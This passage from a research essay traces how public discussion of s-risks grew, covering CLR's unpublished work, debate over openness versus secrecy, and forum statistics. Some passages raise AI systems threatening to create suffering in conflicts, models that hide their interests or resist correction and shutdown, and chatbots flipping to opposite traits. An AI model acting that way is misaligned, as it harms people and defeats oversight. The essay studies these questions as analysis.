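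Suleyman's argument applies better to some policies than to others. A rule against user cruelty restricts people and doesn't require the model to believe anything about itself. Telling a model during training that it may be a moral patient is more likely to affect how it behaves. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on constitutions that differ only on this point and comparing how readily each accepts being corrected or shut down. They should also check that a model trained to deny having interests hasn't just learned to hide them.

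### Whether AI welfare opened the subject

Concern for digital minds has brought some of the ideas behind s-risks to audiences that early writers like Tomasik rarely reached. Metzinger gave a lecture on artificial suffering at the European Parliament in October 2017, four months after Sotala posted Daniel's talk on LessWrong. 80,000 Hours lists a podcast with Sebo about digital minds among its resources on s-risks. Mogensen and colleagues say that seriously dystopian futures involving digital minds are easy to imagine, and call suffering an obvious source of concern.

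But people in official settings have still avoided discussing the largest possibilities. Metzinger, who belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, says that the group deliberately removed the risk of a suffering explosion and two other speculative risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists thought that discussing such things would spoil their marketing. Metzinger was on the losing side of that argument. If his account is accurate, the group clearly avoided discussing something very close to an s-risk, for reasons unrelated to extortion or readers' distress.

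AI welfare also lets people discuss suffering without mentioning s-risks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes the backlash to Anthropic's ban as being about empathy, users' control, and whether software should be treated like a person. Someone could take either side without thinking about trillions of minds. The word "welfare" is also neutral because it covers happiness as well as misery, much like "cooperation" in research on conflict. Shulman and Bostrom write largely about digital minds that might be happier than any human, and avoid calling them "utility monsters", the usual philosophical term, because it could be offensive.

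The effect therefore seems mixed. It is now respectable to ask whether a program can suffer and whether each copy counts separately, questions that used to be among the strangest parts of the case for s-risks. But taking them seriously doesn't require concern about astronomical suffering, and many people who work on AI welfare have no need to consider it. Work on s-risks also influenced work on AI welfare, since Tomasik was writing about suffering subroutines 13 years before Long and colleagues cited him.

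Many of the same people appear in both fields. Gloor, Daniel and Beckstead all commented on Shulman and Bostrom's paper, and Shulman had debated s-risks on LessWrong in 2017. Macroscopic Ventures funds work on both AI welfare and conflict between AI systems. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation listed rights for sentient digital minds and the moral relevance of artificial consciousness among topics it considered very important, but left them out of its main research agenda because they didn't fit its focus on conflict. Other groups therefore had room to develop the subject in their own terms.

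In comments on the paper in which Metzinger set out his four conditions for suffering, Vinding warned that if scientists discovered exactly which physical processes produce suffering, malevolent people could use the knowledge to create it more efficiently. Metzinger thanked Vinding in the paper and included the warning in a footnote, agreeing that preventing such misuse should be a priority.

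## What is still withheld and whether it should be

Metzinger chose to print Vinding's warning even though it pointed out how someone could misuse the research he was calling for. The warning gives no details of the physical processes that produce suffering, because nobody knows them yet. Researchers with more specific ideas about how s-risks could come about face a harder decision about what to publish, and some of them keep part of their work private.

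### What CLR keeps private

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026 on its *Research* page, though many are on related subjects such as decision theory and forecasts of AI progress. Some of the outputs state CLR's worst fears plainly. In a 2024 research agenda, Mia Taylor wrote that CLR was mainly concerned about AI systems deliberately creating suffering during conflicts with one another.

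The clearest gap in published work concerns when and how to intervene against s-risks. Staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) developed frameworks for deciding this in 2025, but much of the research "remains non-public", according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). CLR did release a memo summarizing earlier internal research on what makes an intervention robust, meaning that it still looks beneficial after allowing for deep uncertainty about the distant future.

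It also condensed an internal "overseer's manual" for its collaborators. The manual is about preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate make deals by reasoning about each other's choices.

CLR doesn't explain in the review why it withholds the research on when to intervene. In 2022 it said it left much of its work unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks could be harmful, but work can also stay private for more ordinary reasons. Some of the nine internal papers that the Effective Altruism Foundation circulated among workshop participants in 2019 may have been unfinished, since the foundation had written less that year than it wanted, including material to share with peers.

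Privacy can also be temporary, as it was for the idea of surrogate goals and for some research on spite. According to *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), staff were studying internally how AI systems could come to want to create suffering, and planned a post to introduce the idea. Work on malevolence slowed in 2021 because a key staff member was ill for most of the year. In 2023 CLR published an article on making AI systems less likely to be spiteful, but its later experiments on the subject are still private.

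The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has not made clear how it decides what to withhold. On an older version of its transparency page, CLR promised to be "as transparent as possible about its activities" and quoted its constitution, under which it publishes the "useful results" of its research to the general public. CLR dropped the promise when it updated the page in October 2026, but publishing research is still among its stated purposes. Donors can look up CLR's 2025 budget, but neither version of the page explains how staff decide that something is too dangerous to publish.

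In 2026 CLR became more open about its research on bargaining. It published its agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April and advertised an August course open to people with no previous contact with its work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how to test whether AI models behave in ways that would rule out such improvements, and DiGiovanni offered to invite collaborators to a private code repository. The code may be private for reasons other than danger, since researchers often withhold tests so that developers don't accidentally train models on the answers.

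### Woods's case for talking openly

In December 2025 Kat Woods, a co-founder of the AI safety organization Nonlinear, published *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a response to people who avoid discussing s-risks from threats because they fear it could give a future AI ideas.

Woods begins by arguing that such threats would not work on most people. If you told the president of the United States that you would torture 10⁵⁰ simulated beings for a billion years unless you got your way, the president would think you were crazy and ignore you. Threatening one identifiable American whose fate could affect the next election would work better. Even a philosopher who cares about simulated beings has loved ones and a career, which are easier for an extorter to threaten.

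This argument is convincing about presidents, but CLR worries more about AI systems that bargain with each other. An AI acting for people who care about all sentient beings would have no family to threaten and might take the simulated victims very seriously. The argument also weakens Woods's case for open discussion, because if threats of this kind hardly ever work, s-risks from threats are less likely and discussion has less to prevent.

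Woods's next argument, which gives the essay its title, is that worrying about giving a superintelligence the idea of threats would be like a snail worrying about giving humans the idea of slime. This is a good reason not to hide the general idea from a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to publish a detailed scheme, which could still help a human criminal or a less capable AI.

Finally, Woods argues that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem. Woods had seen no massive, clear progress on s-risks, and would not have wanted to depend on a few researchers' judgement even if there had been. This is the most important of the three arguments because it is about what openness could achieve, whereas the other two are only about why openness would do little harm. However, a closed circle can recruit more people without publishing everything it knows.

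### The reply and the unilateralist's curse

One critical reply came from James Faville, an independent s-risk researcher who had previously worked at CLR and interned at CRS. Faville thought the arguments had merit but were not new, and that there were plausible counterarguments. Faville was unsure whether more openness would do good or harm, and would have kept roughly the existing level of caution, with a little more in some respects and a little less in others.

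Faville didn't spell out the counterarguments, but did explain why cautious people might not want to. Arguing about whether an idea is dangerous often means discussing the idea, so the people who worry most may stay out of the argument. Public debate will then seem to favour openness more than it should. This is a fair point, but readers can't judge the case for caution without seeing the counterarguments.

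Faville is cautious about only part of the subject. In another forum comment, Faville wrote that once digital minds exist, sadists might easily create many copies in extreme suffering, and supported slowing down research on copying human brains into computers. The comment describes what could happen but not how to do it.

Faville's main objection was that Woods might have acted alone. When several people can each release something, and some misjudge the danger, whoever is least worried makes the decision. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people separately consider publishing an idea that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if all ten mean well. If they publish only when a majority is in favour, the chance falls to about one in 7,000.

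Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give an example from pest control. The authorities refused permission to release an animal virus, but somebody released it anyway and it spread. Whoever released it may well have known about the refusal, but a writer who publishes a dangerous idea may have no way of knowing that others considered publishing it and decided not to.

To avoid the curse, Faville recommended that writers first discuss any doubts thoroughly in private with people who were more concerned. Writers who still disagreed should find out how widely opinions varied and consider whether they themselves were mistaken. If Woods had not already done this, Faville suggested taking the essay down until it was done. Woods answered that private conversations with "a bunch of people" had produced no persuasive arguments, and invited readers to offer some.

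That answer only partly meets the objection. Woods didn't say how many of those people opposed publication, and one would expect both the person who most underestimates the danger and someone who is right to remain unpersuaded.

Caution can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the idea would do good, each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, and any one of them can veto it. The chance that at least one person blocks it is again about 65%. Going by the majority makes both mistakes rare, but only if people judge independently. Ten people who learned about s-risks from the same organization could easily all make the same mistake.

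The curse also matters less when an idea is already public, because one more essay changes little. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much Woods's essay added to what was already public.

### Weighing the benefits against the harm

Suppose openness prompts work that removes a fraction *a* of an s-risk, while the publicity raises the risk by a fraction *b*. A risk of R then becomes R(1 − *a*)(1 + *b*), which is smaller than R only if *b* is less than *a*/(1 − *a*).

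If *a* is 5%, for example, *b* must stay below 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, for the overall risk to fall. With the same *a* and a starting risk of 1%, the overall risk falls to about 0.98% if *b*, the increase from publicity, is 3%, but rises to about 1.03% if *b* is 8%.

The answer can differ greatly between the general subject and a specific scenario. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What the writer does | Risk removed (*a*) | Risk added (*b*) | Overall change in risk |
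|---|---|---|---|
| Warns the public that AI systems might threaten to cause suffering | 2% | 0.1% | Falls by about 1.9% |
| Publishes a detailed plan for making such a threat | 0.1% | 1% | Rises by about 0.9% |
| Shows the same plan to ten trusted researchers | 0.08% | 0.01% | Falls by about 0.07% |

A general warning can attract researchers and funders, and it adds little danger because the idea is already widely available. With these numbers, the warning would make things worse only if publicity did more than about 20 times as much harm as assumed. A detailed plan is useful to far fewer people, and the few who could work on a defence can read it without it being made public. Publishing it would have to do about ten times as much good as assumed for the benefit to equal the harm.

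Showing the plan to ten researchers achieves most of the benefit with much less danger. A writer considering publication should therefore compare publishing with both sharing the plan privately and telling nobody. EAF's 2019 advice to send riskier texts directly to other researchers makes sense on these assumptions.

Writers can also keep a scenario specific without making it dangerous by replacing a dangerous detail with a harmless one. Baumann explained surrogate goals using the example of a platinum sphere, and Oesterheld and colleagues tested them with threats to burn money. Readers could follow the reasoning without learning anything about how to threaten someone with mass suffering.

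Nobody can estimate *a* and *b* with much confidence, because no s-risk of this kind has happened. Estimating *b* also means guessing who will read a text and what they would have thought of without it. Even if an AI threatened to cause astronomical suffering, it would probably be impossible to tell whether an essay had inspired the threat.

The benefit is just as uncertain. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, senior staff wrote that their best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet robust enough to carry out. If the work that openness prompts could backfire, *a* might even be negative, and openness would then do harm even if the publicity itself did none. The two quantities are also linked, since an article that attracts many researchers will probably attract other readers too.

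Publishing and waiting can both be irreversible. Waiting is tempting when the numbers are this uncertain, because a writer who waits can still publish later, while a publication can't be taken back. But advice on avoiding rash commitments is useless to AI systems that have already made them.

### What secrecy costs

Private research gets less criticism, so mistakes can last longer. In 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to have outside experts judge the quality and impact of its work, and considered surveys, interviews and close assessments of particular papers. A year later, it admitted that it still had no systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers". Staff blamed a lack of time, and said the problem was hard to solve because CLR's priorities were unusual. Secrecy must also have made it harder, though staff didn't blame it, because outsiders can't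 volunteer criticism of papers they haven't seen.

Published ideas have fared better. In 2021 Vojta Kovařík published a formal treatment of objections to surrogate goals, having done most of the work during a trial period at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In February 2026 CLR invited outsiders to a workshop on what AI companies could do to make safe Pareto improvements more likely. The participants said CLR needed to clarify its concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour, and CLR included both in the agenda it published two months later. The workshop shows that outside criticism can be useful and that people can give it before anything is public.

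Private papers also make it harder for newcomers to catch up alone, and they may waste months on an idea that someone has already rejected in an unpublished draft. In 2020 CLR thought one of its main bottlenecks was helping people who were already interested to catch up with its thinking. The next year it ran two introductory seminars, each for about 15 people.

Secrecy may also affect who joins the field. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in 2020 that people interested in s-risks seemed to be mostly male and white, possibly even more so than in EA as a whole. The center found that its ties to potential applicants from under-represented groups were often fewer and weaker, and it considered relying less on informal networking. Sharing papers privately also depends on informal networking, so people outside those networks may never hear that the papers exist.

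Private work also forces critics and donors to rely on trust. CLR mostly withholds the frameworks meant to show whether its projects will reduce s-risks or make them worse, which is what a sceptical donor would want to know. A donor who sees only a summary can't check the argument for its conclusion. The donor also can't tell whether CLR has withheld a report because it is dangerous, unfinished or unconvincing.

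Outsiders can easily confuse these explanations. Faville once mentioned having written two draft reports during internships, one on animal advocacy and the other on helping artificial sentience. Faville said they still needed editing and offered to share them with anyone doing relevant work. Without that comment, someone who heard about the drafts might have assumed they contained something hazardous.

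CLR could avoid much of this downside without publishing anything dangerous. It could list the subjects of its unpublished reports, mark each as hazardous or merely unfinished, and let a few experts from outside its circle read the hazardous ones in confidence. The list might attract some attention, but an entry as vague as "strategic threats" would reveal nothing CLR hasn't already said in public.

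Computer security offers a partial model for the hazardous reports. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the program's maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. AI companies could similarly be the first to receive reports about s-risks, and CLR is already preparing proposals for them. But a software company can normally repair its own program, whereas an AI company acting alone can't prevent threats between its systems and everyone else's.

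## Which causes best explain the change

People write about s-risks in public far more often than they did in 2017, although CLR keeps much of its research private. Possible reasons include an agreement between people working on s-risks and people working on extinction risks, more money, a turn from moral argument to practical research, rapid progress in AI, and concern for the welfare of AI systems. Of these, the turn to practical research fits the timing best and concern for AI welfare fits it worst. But much of the earlier silence may simply have been because most people thought s-risks were too unlikely, or too hard to prevent, to be worth discussing.

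### Counting posts

Posts that users have tagged as about s-risks are the easiest thing to count. The EA Forum had 145 of them by early March 2026, and LessWrong had 65 by August. The table covers the full years from 2017 to 2025. The median is the middle score among a year's posts.

| Year | Tagged posts on the EA Forum | Median score on the EA Forum | Tagged posts on LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
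| 2017 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| 2018 | 4 | 43 | 2 |
| 2019 | 1 | 41 | 6 |
| 2020 | 5 | 70 | 3 |
| 2021 | 10 | 50 | 4 |
| 2022 | 21 | 52 | 7 |
| 2023 | 28 | 39 | 10 |
| 2024 | 24 | 53 | 2 |
| 2025 | 39 | 23 | 14 |

The EA Forum had 285 posts on all subjects in 2017 and 442 in 2018, and fewer than one in a hundred were about s-risks. The number of users then grew until November 2022, so some of the increase in s-risk posts up to that point probably happened because people were writing more about everything. But the number of s-risk posts in 2025 was almost twice that of 2022, even though forum activity fell through 2023 and 2024.

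Tag counts are a rough guide because users add tags by hand. The EA Forum's list omits Drescher's 2023 post on AI hell but includes a criticism of rewilding and a student's question about leaving dentistry for computer science. On LessWrong, five of the six tagged posts from 2019 are parts of Clifton's research agenda. Four of the 13 from 2026 are similarly worded posts about whether extreme pain destroys consciousness, and each scored one point. Inconsistent tagging can't explain the general rise on the EA Forum, which is too large, but differences of a few posts between years mean little.

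### Why scores mislead

The change looks much larger in the scores of the best-known posts. On the EA Forum, Daniel's talk scored 13 in 2017, Althaus and Baumann's essay on malevolent people scored 353 in 2020, and Baumann's book announcement scored 294 in 2022.

These figures are hard to compare because the 2017 post was a link to a YouTube video and far fewer people used the forum then. Late in 2018, the forum changed its software and began counting established users' votes as more than one point. Scores also depend on the audience. EA Italy's post of the talk in Italian scored 1 in 2023, but this is weak evidence that the subject had become taboo again.

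A low score also doesn't mean that nobody cared. On LessWrong, the same talk scored 31 but drew 106 comments, ten more than the malevolence essay on the EA Forum. In January 2018, a long essay by Gloor on priorities for people especially concerned with preventing bad futures scored 78 on the EA Forum, six times the talk's score there seven months earlier.

The median score is a better guide than a few famous posts, and it hasn't risen since 2020. Apart from 2017, when there were only two posts, it was lowest in 2025. More people were writing about s-risks, but the typical post got fewer points, perhaps because fewer readers were voting. So the numbers are evidence that raising the subject became more common, but not that it became more popular.

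### Agreement between the two groups

If the 2019 guidelines opened up the subject, the organizations that endorsed them should have started giving s-risks more space at about that time, and there are signs that they did. In its review of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation cited the 80,000 Hours job board and edits to a text called "The Long-Term Future" as examples of s-risks being better represented. CEA's 2017 handbook of effective altruism had a chapter with the same title, which Knutsson (2019) had criticized for presenting ethics one-sidedly. If this was the same text, EAF had influence over it that Knutsson lacked.

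Knutsson also says that in 2016 Pablo Stafforini, who was compiling a reading list on effective altruism, thought that EAF was underrepresented and asked for suggestions. Knutsson proposed Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering. Stafforini replied that he had added it, but Knutsson couldn't find it on the list in March 2018 and didn't know whether someone had removed it. By June 2022 the EA Forum had a page about s-risks that recommended the same essay. The page's latest editor signed as Pablo and was probably Stafforini.

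This change is real, but the agreement may have had little to do with it. An essay on astronomical suffering belongs on a page about s-risks, while a general reading list has less room for one.

The two groups cooperated closely enough to affect the definition of an s-risk. Gloor later explained that he and his colleagues changed it partly to coordinate better with longtermists who don't put suffering first. Under the old definition, a galaxy-wide utopia where people sometimes had headaches could count as an s-risk, and readers might have thought the researchers wanted to prevent such a utopia.

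However, some people took s-risks seriously without joining the agreement. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute had quoted several of EAF's publications in its research agenda, but a message from Torges that Knutsson published suggests the institute had reservations about endorsing the guidelines.

The agreement also can't explain why pessimists became more outspoken, since EAF had asked them to be less so. In 2021 DiGiovanni published a critique of the claim that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, and it scored 155 on the EA Forum. A 2022 essay, *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, scored 147 and drew 119 comments. Both were about whether the future is worth saving, a question that EAF preferred its writers to avoid.

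### Money

Salaries and grants don't fully explain the rise in writing. If they did, writing should have grown and shrunk with budgets, but the busiest year came after CLR had cut its spending, and was also the year CLR lost two of its leaders. Salaries and grants did pay for some of the 145 posts on the EA Forum, 20 of which are announcements by EAF, CLR or CRS about things like jobs, courses, fundraising and staff changes. The rise is just as clear without those announcements, from 4 posts in 2020 to 18 in 2022 and 34 in 2025.

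Funding probably did more to produce the most prominent work than to increase the number of posts. The three highest-scoring posts all came from Althaus or Baumann, who had worked for organizations in the field. They are the malevolence essay, the book announcement and an essay on fanatical ideologies. Althaus posted the last of these in February 2026, and it scored 204. The forum estimates that it takes 84 minutes to read, and few people write anything that long in their spare time.

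Others wrote about s-risks without being paid by an s-risk organization. The script for the 2024 animated video won a contest run by the video's makers, and many of the tagged forum posts are questions from newcomers, who were presumably unpaid.

Knutsson thought money could have the opposite effect. He understood why few people in EA would publicly criticize it, since doing so could hurt their chances of getting a job or a grant. If he was right, the same grant could pay some people to study s-risks and discourage others from saying what they thought about the future. Counting published posts can't reveal this, because it leaves out what people decided not to write.

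### From moral argument to practical research

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) said that feedback from other longtermists led it to shift from public moral advocacy to research, which it considered more pressing anyway. It said it had also encouraged others concerned about s-risks to make the same change. Critics had told EAF that its presentations were often too long and broad, and might strike people as absurd.

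EAF had reasons to say it had taken good advice rather than given in to pressure. It was asking readers for donations and had recently received $1 million from a funder that had been ambivalent about its work. But EAF also listed its mistakes in the same review, so the account isn't purely self-congratulatory.

The dates support EAF's work as an explanation. Clifton's agenda came out in December 2019 and the malevolence essay in April 2020. The number of tagged posts on the EA Forum then rose every year until 2023. Researchers interested in the subject could now work on bargaining or on tests for dangerous personality traits, whereas five years earlier they mainly had an argument about how much suffering matters.

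It is less clear that readers preferred practical writing in general. The malevolence essay scored far higher than two introductions to suffering-focused ethics, which scored 80 in 2021 and 57 in 2024. But a link to Clifton's agenda, which was as practical as anything EAF had produced, scored only 64. Readers may have liked the malevolence essay because it was about dictators, whom they could worry about without a theory of digital minds.

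People also continued to make moral arguments. In October 2025, an essay arguing that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering scored 78, more than three times that year's median, and drew 34 comments. The turn to research seems to have given more people a way into the subject without replacing moral argument.

### Faster progress in AI

The number of EA Forum posts on these risks doubled in 2021 and again in 2022. ChatGPT made powerful AI stop seeming hypothetical to many people, but it can't explain most of this growth, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, after 18 of that year's 21 posts had appeared. Earlier language models might have had some effect, but they impressed far fewer people.

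AI progress fits better as an explanation for what people posted about next. In 2022, 3 of 21 titles mentioned AI, a GPT model, or artificial or digital minds, compared with 11 of 28 in 2023. The highest-scoring LessWrong post tagged s-risks is *The Waluigi Effect*, from March 2023, with a score of 654. It argues that training a chatbot to be well behaved can make it easier to bring out a character with the opposite traits. An idea like that was hard to discuss before people had chatbots to try it on.

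The trend didn't last, though. AI kept improving quickly, but only 1 of the 24 titles from 2024 mentions it, and 9 of the 39 from 2025. Titles are a crude measure, since an essay about malevolent leaders can be largely about AI without mentioning it in the title. Even so, if AI's progress had caused the trend, the trend should have been steadier.

One participant, Drescher, did explain how recent models had affected their thinking. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Drescher put the chance that several powerful AI systems would emerge at about the same time at perhaps 90%, citing the gradual improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 rather than the speed of progress. With several such systems, one failure to cooperate could start a war. Drescher guessed that s-risks were 1–10% as likely as this situation, which gives a probability of 0.9–9%, and widened the range to 0.1–10%. Someone who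 expected one AI to get far ahead of the others would have had much less reason to worry about conflict between them.

### Concern for AI welfare

AI welfare became a serious subject too late to explain most of the change. The report by Long and colleagues came out in 2024, and Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations in 2025. The EA Forum was already getting 28 posts about s-risks a year by the end of 2023, up from one in 2019.

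Interest in AI welfare could have contributed to the increase in 2025, but there is little sign of it in what people wrote. On the EA Forum, four of that year's 39 titles are about AI sentience, suffering or welfare, a smaller share than in 2021, when two of the ten titles were about artificial sentience or suffering. Some people were interested in both AI welfare and risks of astronomical suffering well before AI companies had welfare policies.

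The argument that attention to AI welfare contributed to the change is strongest outside these forums. A newspaper reader who learned in 2026 that a company had banned cruelty to its chatbot may have wondered for the first time whether software could suffer. That reader is unlikely to write a forum post about s-risks and may never hear the term.

### Whether there was ever a taboo

Most people may not have discussed s-risks because they had never thought much about them, whereas all these explanations apply only if something had been stopping them. One LessWrong regular who was shaken by Daniel's talk in 2017 had never thought the subject through, though he wasn't afraid of it. He explained that he had previously assumed s-risks were much less likely than extinction, so it was fine not to worry about them.

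The way the research began may have contributed to this. Gloor has said that people with suffering-focused values started working on s-risks because of how bad they could be, not because they seemed especially likely or easy to prevent. People who cared less about suffering had little reason to join them.

Drescher's values show how large such differences can be. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Drescher demands about ten years of extreme bliss in return for one second of extreme suffering, a ratio of roughly 300 million to one, though the figure varies greatly between imagined cases. One reader replied that they focused more on good experiences than on suffering alone, and thought about s-risks only when they were widespread enough to be effectively existential risks. The reader also advised Drescher to ask people to do something specific instead of asking why they weren't obsessed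 with the topic.

The low-interest explanation also fits EAF's statement that the two groups had collaborated little until 2018, since people who merely have other priorities don't collaborate much either. It fits the rise in posts too, because each new essay, course or organization gave a few more people a reason to be interested.

But it can't account for everything. Yudkowsky did ban discussion of the basilisk, EAF did ask its writers to avoid pessimistic conclusions, and CLR has withheld research it thought could do harm. In December 2025, Kat Woods still saw a need to defend open discussion in *ASI Already Knows About Torture*. A few months later, the essay had a score of only 2 on the EA Forum, although readers may have disliked the argument without wanting less discussion.

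Most likely, a small number of people knew a lot about s-risks and were careful about what they said, while nearly everyone else had little interest. This caution and lack of interest could reinforce each other. If the people with the best arguments keep them private, others have no reason to revise their view that s-risks are unlikely. And a writer who expects readers to be uninterested or scornful has another reason to keep quiet.

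An anonymous survey could help to show whether people had mainly been uninterested in s-risks or reticent about them. Reticent people would report more worry than their public writing suggests, while uninterested people would give s-risks a low probability or a low priority even in private. A survey now couldn't settle what people thought in 2017, but it could show how much they are still holding back.
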